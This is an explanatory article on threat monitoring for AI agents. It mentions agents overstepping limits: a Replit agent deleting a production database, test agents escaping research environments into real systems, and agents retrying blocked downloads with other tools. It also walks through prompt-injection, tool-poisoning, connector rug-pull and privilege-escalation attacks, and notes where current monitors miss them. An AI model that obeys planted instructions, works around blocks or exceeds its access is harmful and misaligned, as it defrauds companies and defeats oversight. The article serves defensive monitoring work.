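# Threat monitoring for AI agents: unauthorised tool calls, impersonation, MCP connector abuse and privilege escalation between agents

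## What AI agents do and the four threats to watch for

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools, step by step, with little or no human approval. A tool is any function that the surrounding software lets the model run, such as reading a file or sending an email. Companies use agents for customer questions, code and paperwork, which requires giving them much of the access an employee would have, including accounts and permission to change things. Threat monitoring for agents means recording what they do and searching those records for signs that an attacker is controlling one.

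Steering is possible because a language model receives everything as one stream of text, including the owner's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email. Models do not reliably separate what they should obey from what they should only read. Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads a widely used list of agent risks, warns in the slide deck *Agentic Security* that "a small planted instruction can flip the entire plan".

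An attacker may not need to break in or steal permissions, because the agent already has them. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, which also promotes the company's own agent security products, describes systems that are "working as designed" while they take steps a human would be unlikely to approve. A monitoring team therefore has to spot harm among actions that the rules allow.

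### A harmless session, step by step

At an invented company, Dana in accounts asks an agent to deal with the invoice that a supplier, Harlow Paper, sent this morning. Everything the agent does on that task, from the first instruction to the last tool call, is one session.

Dana signs in with her own account and types her request. Before any tool runs, the model reads her request along with text she doesn't see: the standing instructions the company wrote for the agent and a description of every tool the agent may use.

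The agent then looks for the email by making a tool call, which is one request to run a function, with its arguments and the result returned. Here the function searches a mailbox, the argument is the supplier's name, and the result is an email with a PDF attached. The credential is an access token that Dana granted when she set up the agent, so the search appears under her name in the mail server's log. The email is the first text in the session that someone outside the company's control wrote for this occasion.

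The agent checks a database to find out whether Harlow Paper is an approved supplier and which bank account the company has on file for it. It reaches the database through MCP (Model Context Protocol), the open standard through which agents find and call external tools. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, and it is often somebody else's product. A connector is an MCP server attached to an agent, together with the credentials the server uses. This connector logs in to the database with a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The account can read every supplier's record, including some that Dana cannot open. The model reads the record that comes back. Since the session began, it has also had in view the description of the connector's tools, which the connector's developer wrote.

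The details match, but the invoice agent cannot pay anyone. The treasury team runs a second agent for that, and the two communicate over A2A (Agent2Agent), an open protocol that lets agents find one another and delegate tasks. The invoice agent presents its own credential to the payments agent, which schedules the transfer using a different credential, its account in the payment system. The payments agent reads a short message with a supplier, an amount and a due date. It never reads Dana's request or the supplier's email, and the message is the only thing that connects its work to her.

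Finally, the invoice agent emails Harlow Paper to say that the money will arrive on Friday. It uses Dana's mail token again, so the reply goes out in her name. When the model writes the reply, it still has all the earlier text in its context, including the PDF.

The delegation chain is the ordered record of who asked whom, from the person who began a task through every agent and tool that acted on it. For the payment, it runs from Dana to the invoice agent, then to the payments agent and the payment system. No single log in this company holds the whole chain. The mail server recorded Dana, the database recorded a service account, and the payment system recorded the payments agent. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) reports that many agents inherit human or system credentials, which creates gaps in attribution that attackers can use.

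The security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches and investigates an organisation's security alerts, would have to notice trouble here. It typically has endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches processes on computers for signs of attack, and a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers logs and runs detection rules over them. The EDR would record a familiar program opening network connections during Dana's session. The SIEM, if the company forwards the right logs, would receive entries for a mailbox search, a database query, a scheduled payment and a sent email, under three different accounts.

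### Four ways for it to go wrong

Attackers usually get in through prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and wording it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The text can arrive in an invoice or an email. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, an email sits unread until somebody asks for a summary of the thread. The agent summarises the correspondence, then sends it outside the company with earlier attachments, without the victim clicking on anything. Prompt injection can lead to any of the four threats below, which are defined by what goes wrong rather than by the attacker's method.

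An unauthorised tool call is one that the task did not warrant, even if the agent has permission to make it. Dana's agent may read her mailbox and send email, so it is technically free to forward last year's contracts to an outside address, but no reading of "deal with this invoice" calls for that. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, a security vendor's guide, uses nearly the same case, in which an attacker tricks an invoice-processing agent into emailing out sensitive documents. Sotiropoulos describes a slower variant, in which a tool accepts requests in ordinary language, such as one to clean out old items. A crafted input leads the agent to count valid records as old, and it stays within policy at every step as it deletes them and mails out a summary with the affected data.

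An agent can do damage without an attacker. According to the same slides, a coding agent at Replit, a software company, made up a maintenance task and deleted a production database. An error like this can look like an attack in the log, and a team that watches for unwarranted calls will catch some of both.

Impersonation means acting under a false identity. The impersonator may be a person writing as Harlow Paper, a program using a stolen copy of Dana's token, or another agent. In one of Sotiropoulos's cases, an attacker registers a fake agent under a cloned descriptor, the file agents use to identify themselves to one another, and the genuine agents begin sending it their coordination messages. Dana's own agent complicates the definition because it acts in her name all day with her consent. This is harmless delegation, but the mail server's log shows her name in the same field whether her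 agent or an impostor is acting.

Connector abuse covers cases in which the connection between an agent and its tools is itself corrupted, such as by a malicious software update or by tool poisoning, which is hiding instructions to the agent in a tool's description or output. ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE (2026), a US nonprofit research organisation, distinguishes poisoned tools from working tools that retrieve malicious data. The model may be misled just as badly in both cases, but the company has to remove a supplier connector that swaps one account number for another, whereas it can delete a malicious invoice and keep the mail tool that retrieved it.

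Privilege escalation between agents happens when a party with few privileges gets an action performed through a more privileged agent. The older name for the mechanism is the confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use it for someone who lacks that authority. In the invoice session, the payments agent is the natural deputy because it can move money for anyone who gets a plausible request to it. Sotiropoulos describes a version in which a credential leaks between agents. A developer's assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, a service that hosts software code, and during a handoff the token leaks to a lower-privileged agent that coordinates work. An attacker can then make a private repository public by sending a request to the lower-privileged agent. The two cases should leave different traces. With a leaked token, a familiar credential is used by an agent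 that never used it before. A misused payments agent still acts under its own account, and only the request behind its action is wrong.

### One incident, all four threats

In a version of Dana's session that goes badly, an attacker sends the email from an address one letter away from Harlow Paper's. The PDF contains text about new bank details, meant for the agent. The agent checks those details through the supplier connector, but the attacker took over the connector's publisher last week. The connector's latest update returns the attacker's account number for this supplier, so the check passes. The invoice agent then asks the payments agent to change the payee and release the money. Neither Dana nor the invoice agent has the authority to do this, but the payments agent does, and it complies. The reply to "Harlow Paper" then goes out with the company's supply contract attached.

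The false sender is impersonation, and the altered update is connector abuse. The change of payee is privilege escalation through the payments agent, and also an unauthorised tool call, since handling the invoice did not require changing the payee. Attaching the contract is a second unauthorised call. If a SOC files the incident under a single heading, such as fake supplier, somebody will block the sender but leave the corrupted connector in place, where it can confirm the same account number in the next session.

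A human approval step might not have prevented the loss. Dana would have seen the agent's false statement that the account matched the database. The statement agreed with what the connector had returned, so to find the error, somebody would have had to look up the supplier's record without using the connector. In a similar example from Sotiropoulos, an attacker plants an entry in an assistant's memory that skews its check of a supplier payment. The assistant reports that the payment meets policy, and a finance operator approves the fraud.

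Published cases overlap in the same way. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) reviewed four reports about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks across its user's systems. In one, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious webpage could inject instructions, cause an unapproved tool call, and plant further instructions that persisted into later prompts. An outsider could then send the agent commands from a remote server. An analyst could reasonably classify that case as prompt injection, tool misuse or a hijacked agent, depending on which log line they saw first.

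### Where the threats sit in the public catalogues

Two catalogues give these threats common names. One is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an online community under a nonprofit foundation that publishes free security guidance. OWASP (2025) released the list on December 10, 2025, after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors and a review board that included people from the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The list is best read as informed judgement about which risks matter. Quite a few contributors work for companies that sell agent security, so they have an interest in which risks it includes.

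Four of its ten entries relate most directly to the threats above: tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) and insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07). Prompt injection belongs mainly under agent goal hijack (ASI01). The remaining entries are unexpected code execution (ASI05), memory and context poisoning (ASI06), cascading failures (ASI08), human–agent trust exploitation (ASI09) and rogue agents (ASI10).

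MITRE's ATLAS is larger and more finely divided. It sorts attacks by tactic, the attacker's aim at a given stage, and by technique, the way of achieving it. Its sixteen tactics include Credential Access and Exfiltration. ATLAS gained a batch of agent-specific techniques in autumn 2025 and has grown quickly since. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit one industry partnership with helping to develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. The ATLAS codes below match the July 2026 release, except the code for Impersonation, which comes from MITRE's undated page *Impersonation*.

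| Threat | OWASP entry | ATLAS entries | Typical trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised tool call | ASI02 | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053); Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | A successful call that nothing in the request explains, such as mail to a new outside address during an invoice task |
| Impersonation | ASI07, ASI03 | Impersonation (AML.T0073); Use Alternate Authentication Material (AML.T0091) | A known name with something new behind it: Dana's token on an unfamiliar machine, or a second agent under an existing agent's name |
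| Connector abuse | ASI04 | AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110); AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109) | A tool description or software version that differs from the one the company approved |
| Escalation between agents | ASI03 | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053); Data from AI Services (AML.T0085) | A privileged agent acts on a request that began with an account unable to do the same thing itself |

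The match is loose in places. ASI03 covers both stolen identity and borrowed authority, so it appears twice. MITRE's Impersonation entry concerns people and organisations, such as vendors, so an agent posing as another agent fits better under OWASP's ASI07. The closest description of privilege escalation is in MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, which describes how an attacker can use an agent to reach tools that its users may not be able to access directly.

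The most obvious benefit of the catalogues is a shared set of names. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a consultancy's assessment, reports that teams without a common vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. However, the names can change. MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation in its autumn 2025 revision, according to its *Updates* (2025), and OWASP's announcement uses "Agent Behavior Hijacking" where the final list has agent goal hijack. An incident report is easier to understand later if it gives the code and the release along with the name.

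A team can also use the list to check its coverage, by asking for each entry which of its logs would show the attack and which rule would raise an alert. For example, AML.T0109, the "rug pull", describes a publisher who releases a harmless component, waits for people to adopt it and then pushes a malicious update. If nothing in Dana's company records the date a connector's version changed, the team has found a gap in its monitoring.

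Neither catalogue gives frequencies. ATLAS labels each technique Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, where Realized means it has been seen in real attacks, and MITRE's OpenClaw review uses this maturity as a proxy for likelihood. The proxy is rough because all four OpenClaw reports describe what security researchers found or built, so a technique that is common in them is common in research but not necessarily in attacks. The labels also change quickly: destroying data through an agent's tools was Demonstrated in February 2026 and Realized by July. Within tool poisoning, hidden code in a tool is Realized, a poisoned description is Demonstrated and a poisoned runtime response is only Feasible. That ordering may help a team decide what to examine first, but it doesn't show whether one session in a thousand or one in ten million is under attack, and alert thresholds depend on that rate.

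Ready-made detection rules are also much scarcer for AI agents than for conventional systems. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, included 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Each analytic describes what to look for in particular logs. By comparison, D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, lists no artifacts yet on its page for AI Agent Tool Invocation. Artifacts are the files, processes and other objects that link an attack to something a defender can watch. Sotiropoulos's slides sensibly recommend monitoring for behavioural drift, unexpected tool use and new communication partners, but a company must write down what it expects of each agent before a SIEM can flag a departure from it.

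## How agent activity differs from an ordinary intrusion

Most of the detection rules a SOC already runs are designed to catch a human intruder. The intruder usually gets in with malware or a stolen password, searches the first computer for more passwords, and uses them to reach other machines until they find something worth taking. Each step leaves a sign that EDR or SIEM rules can detect: foreign code, a login from an unexpected place, a program starting another that it normally would not, one machine connecting to others, or an account departing from its past behaviour. All five signs are unreliable for AI agents, because harmless agents produce them all day and an agent that an attacker has taken over may produce none.

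### How each sign fails

Antivirus software looks for foreign code by recognising known malware and flagging files that few other computers have. A coding agent, which writes and runs software on a developer's machine, keeps producing files that no other computer has. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) reviewed alerts for Intezer, a company that sells automated alert triage, and found that even the genuine, signed installer for the Claude desktop app set off a rule called "Ransomware Operations detected" at several companies. In the fraud against Dana's company, by contrast, the PDF held only text and the connector's update came from its usual publisher.

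Ordinary intruders were already moving away from malware. The Hacker News, a trade news site, cites a finding by the security vendor CrowdStrike that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, and says this shift led vendors to monitor behaviour instead. AI agents now add their own activity to those behavioural signals, which makes intruders harder to pick out.

Rules for detecting stolen logins flag a password or token used on a new device or in a new application. An employee who connects an AI assistant to a work account creates that kind of event, and Fishbein found alerts for first sign-ins to OpenAI and for access granted to ChatGPT. But an attacker who steers Dana's agent does not trigger these rules, because the agent is still using the usual token from the usual machine.

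EDR identifies odd processes by checking which program started them. A word processor that starts a command shell is suspicious because word processors rarely need one, but coding agents start shells constantly. Fishbein traced alerts for a "reverse TCP shell", a connection that gives an outsider a command line, to OpenAI's coding agent Codex looking for a free port on the developer's own computer and running a project script. An agent can also do harm without starting a new process. Dana's agent sends mail from within its own program, so the EDR records the same program and sort of connection whether the message contains a delivery date or a supply contract.

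SentinelOne's product chief, Chris Corde, goes further in an interview with Alspach (2026), *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*, saying that traditional EDR cannot see agents because they sit inside agent platforms. SentinelOne sells security products for AI, and the claim is too broad. It fits an office agent like Dana's much better than a coding agent, whose shells and commands EDR records in some detail.

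In Fishbein's data, one rule for detecting movement between machines, at one customer, accounted for 55% of all alerts that received a "critical" verdict. The rule was meant to catch an intruder copying tools from one computer to another, but it fired when a developer's coding agent ran Expand.exe, a Windows program for unpacking files, while setting up its shell. The attack on Dana's company did cross from one system to another, but as an ordinary A2A message on the route that every genuine payment takes.

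Comparing an account with its own past works well when one person uses the account. But Dana now shares her mailbox with an agent, which may open a few hundred messages in a minute to answer her question. If a SOC widens its definition of normal to allow for that, a single email to an outside address will not stand out. According to Fishbein, when a computer did something suspicious without its user's knowledge, an attacker had probably taken it over, but now the analyst must first find out whether an agent did it.

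### Why better behavioural rules only go so far

Canale and Soulis (2026) argue in *Detecting Shadow AI* that a more careful description of agent behaviour may not solve this. Their paper is about finding agents that employees have installed without approval, but much of the reasoning also applies here.

A running program *p* can be described by two sets of observations, its behaviour β(*p*) and its identity ι(*p*). Behaviour includes the process tree and the number and timing of connections. Identity covers the names of the product, its signer and the service it connects to. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*). A detector *f* that uses only β must give the same result for both (*f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*)). If *a* is an agent and *b* is an ordinary script, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm on the script.

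To see how much this matters, Canale and Soulis built synthetic agents and gave three of them a twin, which ran the same script with the same shell but contacted a non-AI service, such as a public index of software packages. They tried two simple rules. One flagged any program with an outbound encrypted connection and a shell among its descendants, and the other applied the same test only to script interpreters and similar programs. Both rules flagged all three twins in all five runs, and both also flagged `npm install`, a command that JavaScript developers use all the time. The researchers' own detector, which also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider, flagged none of the nine harmless workloads and found all twelve agents in most runs. This was a small test on one author's workstation, and they had changed two of the detector's rules after seeing earlier results. They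 accept that a richer behavioural detector might do better, for example by using the timing between a model's reply and the next command.

Identity can distinguish an agent from an installer, but not a hijacked agent from the same agent before the hijacking, because the product, AI provider and account are all unchanged. If the attacker only wants the agent to read a file and send an email, β may be unchanged too, and then no detector that works from processes and connections can distinguish the two sessions. The sessions differ in what somebody asked the agent to do and what text it read, and a list of processes shows neither.

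### What existing rules catch on developers' machines

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, published in July 2026 by its research unit, X-Ops, gives the clearest picture of harmless agents setting off these rules. Sophos sells endpoint protection and a managed monitoring service. X-Ops took seven days of June 2026 data from the engine that monitors behaviour on customers' Windows computers, and picked out rules that had fired on activity started by an AI agent. It counted unique machines, so an agent that repeatedly retried the same command could not dominate the totals.

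Among Sophos rules that block an action, credential access (getting at stored passwords and similar secrets) made up 56.2% of the hits and execution (running code in the ways intruders do) made up 28.8%. Among its silent rules, which record an action without stopping it, the largest groups were evasion, at 38.5%, and command and control (traffic between an intruder and the computers they have taken over), at 34.0%.

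One rule produced 42.6% of the credential-access hits. It fires when a process uses Windows' built-in data protection functions to decrypt credentials saved in a browser. Sophos traced one example to GStack, a popular add-on that lets Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, operate a browser. Sophos judges the activity almost certainly benign but says the rule is right to fire. In another example, which looks worse, Claude closed the running browser, ran a script against its credential store and separately listed the credentials stored by Windows.

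The case that should worry SOC analysts most began when Codex tried to download a Python installer from the genuine python.org site. It used certutil, a Windows certificate tool that intruders often use for downloads, and Sophos's engine blocked it. A second later Codex tried again with a different destination for the file, and ten minutes after that it tried several more variations. Three seconds later it switched to bitsadmin, another built-in Windows tool, which the engine also blocked. Analysts have long read this kind of switching as evidence of a person at the keyboard, because a simple script usually stops when it fails. Sophos calls it "exactly what separates an active adversary from a dumb script", but harmless agents now do it routinely.

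The percentages describe the mix of rule hits, but Sophos does not give the number of machines, so readers cannot work out how often an agent triggers a rule. The company says the shift is not large yet. The judgement that the activity was harmless also depends on context. When the coding agent Cursor tried to put a script in the Windows startup folder, Sophos could not confirm what the script was for.

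### What reaches the SOC

Fishbein's review gives the total number of alerts, which the Sophos study does not. About 73,000 of the roughly 16.9 million alerts, or 0.43%, related to AI. These AI-related alerts grew by 685%, nearly eightfold, from February to June 2026. The increase is more certain than its exact rate, because Fishbein applies the 685% once to the share of alerts and once to their volume, and elsewhere gives the growth as 18-fold in six months.

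Of the AI-related alerts, 94.1% (nearly 69,000) were noise, meaning legitimate activity that tripped a rule. Another 5.8% (about 4,200) were real exposures, where an agent had created a risk without any attacker involved. In one, an agent copied every secret in a Mac's password store to a temporary file to read a single token. Real attacks made up 0.02%, or about fifteen alerts. None of the confirmed attacks came from an organisation's own agent. Fishbein's main examples are phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait.

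For the noisiest rules, between 77% and 99% of alerts were for harmless activity. The false positive rate is a different measure, the share of harmless sessions that raise an alert. It can be low even when nearly all of a rule's alerts are false, because the rule may fire on very few sessions.

The 0.02% figure is uncertain. Intezer's business is closing alerts automatically, and its system closed 81.7% of these without an analyst seeing them, while only 5.4% went to a person. Fishbein reports no check of how often the sorting was wrong. Because there were so few attacks, even a small error rate could change the figure a lot. If one in every thousand "noise" alerts were really an attack, that would add nearly seventy attacks to the fifteen.

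The larger problem is that both studies start from alerts raised by existing rules, so they miss a hijacked agent that forwards a contract without triggering an alert. The 0.02% is therefore a share of alerts and can't substitute for the base rate, which is the share of all sessions that attackers have reached.

There is some evidence that agents can be hijacked without security tools detecting it. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* (2026) describes controlled tests in which Tenet Security planted text in error reports that coding agents read through a connector. When a developer asked for the errors to be fixed, the agents ran Tenet's code 85% of the time. According to the article, EDR and firewalls miss the attack because every step is authorised. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports Tenet's claim more cautiously, as a warning that such tools "may struggle", which seems more accurate. A hijacked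 agent that decrypted browser passwords would trigger the same Sophos rule as a harmless agent that did so, but one that used only its normal tools might not trigger any rule.

Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviews 86 cases tagged for AI involvement that the company's monitoring staff handled in the twelve months to the end of June 2026. Of these, 34 were genuine attacks, 25 were harmless developer tools that triggered behavioural rules, and 27 only contained an AI keyword. Four more cases found by other means brought the number of attacks to 38. In 30 of those, attackers impersonated AI software, mostly with fake installers, which ordinary malware detection can handle.

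Sophos found no confirmed case of an agent driving an intrusion with minimal human involvement. In two cases, a malicious software package had run on a customer's machine, and Sophos could not determine whether a person or an agent had installed it. Even this carefully reviewed set may therefore include unidentified hijacked agents. A hijack that looked like an employee's mistake would probably not have received the AI tag.

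The same review contains the best evidence in favour of conventional detection. OpenAI's test agents escaped a research environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic found three cases in 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model reached real systems. Sophos notes that existing detections caught the activity in both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Those agents entered systems they were not authorised to use, which leaves the ordinary signs of an intrusion, but a hijacked agent that stays within its own access may not leave them.

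### Narrowing a rule or leaving it alone

A SOC that receives these alerts has to decide, rule by rule, whether to make an exception for agents. The Hacker News explains how to limit an exception by parent process (the agent's program and whatever it starts), by the agent's project or temporary folder, or by the reputation of the site the agent downloads from. It advises against exceptions for credential access, because decrypting a browser's passwords is still unsafe when an agent does it.

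| Activity that trips the rule | Treatment for a known agent | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a genuine AI product | Narrow | Check the vendor's signature as well as the file name |
| Oddly formatted PowerShell commands | Narrow | Limit the exception to the agent's processes and project folder |
| Downloading with built-in Windows tools | Narrow with care | Require a reputable destination, and keep recording repeated switching between tools |
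| Decrypting or listing stored credentials | Keep firing | The exposure is the same whoever causes it |
| Adding startup items or opening public tunnels | Keep firing | The access can outlast the session |

Sources disagree about downloads. The Hacker News counts an agent retrying a download as noise that a SOC can usually exclude, whereas Sophos lists cycling through download tools as suspicious whoever does it. A reasonable compromise is to suppress an alert only when the agent is known and the destination is reputable. This would have suppressed the alerts about python.org, but not alerts about the same behaviour aimed at an unknown site.

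Broad alert exceptions are best avoided because they can hide attacks. Suppose a SOC reduces noise by suppressing every alert whose parent process is `claude.exe`. Prompt injection works through the agent, so anything a hijacked agent runs will have that same parent, and the exception will suppress alerts throughout the attack. An exception based on the name alone may also hide attacks that involve no agent. In one case Sophos reviewed, a file called `claude.exe` was a repackaged program that loaded malware.

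On July 23, 2026, Elastic, which sells SIEM and endpoint software, observed a session that shows why analysts should not close a case just because the parent process is trusted. On a developer's Mac, commands run under Claude Code logged in to a web address at a free tunnelling service (which gives a program on a laptop a public address) and fetched spending figures. The session opened another tunnel, then installed startup items to keep the link alive, one of which ran a check every minute.

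This could be a developer using an agent to run a small dashboard they wanted to reach from elsewhere, or somebody maintaining access to a machine that isn't theirs. Elastic does not decide between the two, and none of its rules alone covered the whole sequence. It recommends reserving alerts for serious outcomes, such as a tunnel or a startup item, whichever agent is in the process tree. Records of an agent merely starting another program are far more common and are better used as context for those alerts.

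### Agents that run without asking

Coding agents normally ask for approval before they run a command or edit files. Most have an option to turn this off, such as `--dangerously-skip-permissions` in Claude Code or `--yolo` in several other agents. Fishbein identifies skipping approval as the main risk among the 5.8% of alerts that were real exposures. If an agent running this way reads and follows a malicious instruction, there may be nobody to refuse the command.

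People turn off approval prompts because they get so many. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts. Hyrax, another vendor, describes an Anthropic test in which people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. One could conclude that turning the prompts off removes very little protection.

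However, prompts are no longer the only check. Claude Code now usually starts in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. In the same test, that model blocked 937 of the 1,053. According to Anthropic's documentation, bypass mode disables both the prompts and the safety checks, with a few exceptions for especially dangerous actions. A SOC therefore needs to know whether a session without prompts is in auto mode or in bypass mode, where almost nothing is reviewed.

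Sessions with prompts switched off are worth searching for separately because, in Fishbein's data, they are both the main exposure and the largest single source of false alarms. A SOC that filters out those alarms will tend to lose sight of the exposure too, unless it has a separate list of where such sessions run.

The option can itself be a sign of attack. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software. Snyk, a security vendor, reports that the malware looked for coding agents installed on the victim's computer and started them with their safeguards off, to search for sensitive files. The agent's parent process in that attack was a package's install script rather than a developer's terminal.

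Elastic's ready-made search, *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass*, checks every five minutes for the relevant options across five coding agents. Splunk's *Linux Auditd AI CLI Permission Override Activated* is a similar search for Linux. According to Elastic's guide, the analyst should establish whether the session ran in an isolated test machine or on somebody's workstation, then review what the agent started afterwards. Elastic's search raises one alert for every start, and Detection.FYI's copy of a later version is tagged "Noise: High". For most teams, a daily list by user and machine will probably be more useful than a stream of alerts, with an immediate alert only where the parent process is unexpected.

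A search of command lines will still get some sessions wrong. Claude Code can read bypass mode from a settings file, and the option then never appears on the command line, so the search has to cover those files too. A variant of the option, `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions`, makes the mode available without switching it on. The session Elastic observed in July used this variant, so the command line alone does not prove that the prompts were off.

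Administrators can avoid much of this work by disabling bypass mode centrally, using a setting that Anthropic documents. Any later attempt to use the mode breaches policy and is worth asking about. Where developers need it, Anthropic says to use it only in isolated environments such as containers or virtual machines. Fishbein recommends isolating AI tools more generally, partly because isolation makes the agent's actions easier to tell from the user's.

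Isolation also makes agents harder to monitor. When Canale and Soulis ran an agent inside WSL 2, the Linux virtual machine built into Windows, every detector they tried on the Windows side missed it. Moving agents into such environments limits the damage they can do, but a company needs to collect logs from inside those environments to see what the agents are doing.

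## Choosing what to record and where

A company can only log the agents it knows about, so it needs an inventory first. Each entry should name the agent and its version, the person responsible for it, the machine or platform it runs on, and its tools and connectors, with the credential each one uses. It should also record whether the agent asks anyone for approval before it acts. The entry for Dana's invoice agent would list the mail token she granted, the service account on the supplier connector, and the credential the agent presents to the payments agent. A reader could then see that the agent can open supplier records that Dana cannot.

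Discovery software can fill in part of this. Microsoft Defender, a suite of security products, now finds local agents on Windows and macOS by watching their activity. According to Microsoft's announcement, *Now generally available* (Bregman, 2026), the feature supports more than 50 agents and MCP servers. Defender lists each agent's version, vendor, process, device, user account and configured MCP servers. Microsoft says the inventory also shows "auto-approve" settings, which helps a SOC find agents that run without asking for approval.

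The list will be incomplete. Defender looks for supported products, so it may miss a script an employee wrote to call a model. A connector listed in the settings may never have been used. The user account shows who runs an agent, but somebody still has to find out who is responsible for it and what it should do.

### What each log source captures

The agent's runtime is the program that passes text to the model and carries out the tool calls the model asks for. It handles Dana's request, the text of the PDF, the tool descriptions, and every call with its result. A runtime log can show what the agent had read before it made an odd call, which is usually the best clue to a prompt injection. But the log covers only the agent's side of the connection. In the fraud against Dana's company, it would record that the supplier connector returned an account number, with no sign that the number was false.

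A gateway is a server that sits between agents and their connectors and forwards each request. It gives a company one log in one format for agents from many vendors, and it can refuse a call before the connector receives it. It records only the requests that pass through it, so it misses a coding agent's own shell commands and calls to any connector that a developer attached directly. Microsoft has a gateway in preview that checks an agent's actions before they run. Trent notes, in a guide to configuring Microsoft's runtime protection, that this gateway does not cover agents that rely on unsupported tools.

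The connector and the service behind it record what happened after a call arrived. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, describes MCP servers as black boxes to the companies that use them, because those companies can usually see only the agent's side. The service needs its own log because the connector may be compromised. In the fraud, comparing the connector's log with the supplier database's log would expose the false account number.

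An identity provider signs people and programs in and issues their tokens. Its log shows when Dana granted the mail token and which program received it. The log normally records little about what the program does afterwards, and a single sign-in can cover hours of tool calls.

The endpoint records processes, files and network connections, within the limits described in the previous section. It records much more when the agent offers hooks, which are points where another program can inspect what the agent is doing. pisinger explains in *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* that Defender can still record an agent's behaviour afterwards without hooks, but with less context. An agent that runs entirely in a cloud service leaves little trace on the user's computer.

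A team that cannot collect all five should probably begin with the runtime log and the logs of the services where an agent could do the most damage, such as mail and payments. The runtime log shows why a call happened, and the service's log is harder for a hijacked agent to falsify. A mismatch between them is worth an alert.

### The fields of a tool-call record

The record below is an invented illustration. It describes the supplier lookup during the fraud, with the notes an analyst might add afterwards.

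| Field | Value | What it tells the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-11-12 09:14:07.312 UTC | Where the call falls among events in other systems |
| Session | ses-4471 | Which other calls belong to the same task |
| Starting user | Dana, accounts | Who began the task, although a service account did the lookup |
| Agent and version | invoice-agent 3.2 | The agent itself has not changed this month |
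| Connector and version | supplier-db 1.8.1 | The company approved 1.8.0 |
| Tool and definition | get_supplier, fingerprint 9c1f… | The tool's description matches the approved one |
| Arguments | supplier: Harlow Paper | The request was reasonable |
| Result | Success, account ending 0932 | The database has an account ending 5517 |
| Approval | None required, read-only tool | Nobody reviewed the call |
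| Credential | svc-supplier-read | The account can read every supplier |
| Trace and call | 7d3e…f3a5, 51c8…6f34 | How to find this call in the connector's log |
| Parent call | 0a94…e27b | The lookup came directly from Dana's request |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short value computed from the tool's full definition, and it changes if anyone edits even one word. A version number alone can miss an edit, because a publisher can rewrite a description without changing the number. In this case the description is unchanged and the connector's version is new, so the analyst would look for the fault in the connector's code.

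The approval field should show whether a person approved the call, a second model approved it, or a rule let it through without review. If a person approved it, the record should include the text they saw, since the agent may have described the action wrongly. The log should store an identifier for the credential, never the token itself.

Commercial formats do not yet cover all of this. Microsoft has published a common format for agent events, version 0.1.0, so that one search can cover logs from several platforms. It requires the time, the number of events, the product that made the record and the format version. The user, session and tool fields are optional, so a valid record may not show who made a request or which tool was used.

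Microsoft's column list for the matching table includes the model's temperature, which controls how varied its answers are. The table has no dedicated column for the agent's version, the tool definition's version, an approval, the credential used or the parent call. A team can put these in the general `AdditionalFields` column, but must then write its own searches for them. The team could compute the fingerprint from the tool's description, which has its own column.

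### Joining calls with a trace identifier

Session numbers link records within one agent. When the invoice agent hands work to the payments agent, the payments agent may start its own session, leaving no link back to Dana. A trace identifier preserves that link because it travels with the request.

The first program to handle Dana's request creates a long random number, the trace ID. Each operation that follows is a span, with an ID of its own, and its record includes the trace ID and the ID of the span that caused it. Before calling another program, the caller puts both its trace ID and its own span ID into the request. The recipient keeps the trace ID, creates a new span, and records the caller's span as its parent. A search for one trace ID then rebuilds the tree:

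```
01 Dana's request
   02 invoice agent searches the mailbox        parent 01
   03 invoice agent looks up the supplier       parent 01
      04 connector queries the database         parent 03
   05 invoice agent messages payments agent     parent 01
      06 payments agent schedules the transfer  parent 05
```

The usual format is Trace Context, from the web standards body W3C. DZone lists the four parts of its main value, `traceparent`: a version, a 16-byte trace ID, the 8-byte ID of the parent span, and flags. For the supplier lookup, the invoice agent would send the connector:

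```
00-7d3e91c04ab25f6886e1d0b79c24f3a5-51c8e07b9d2a6f34-01
```

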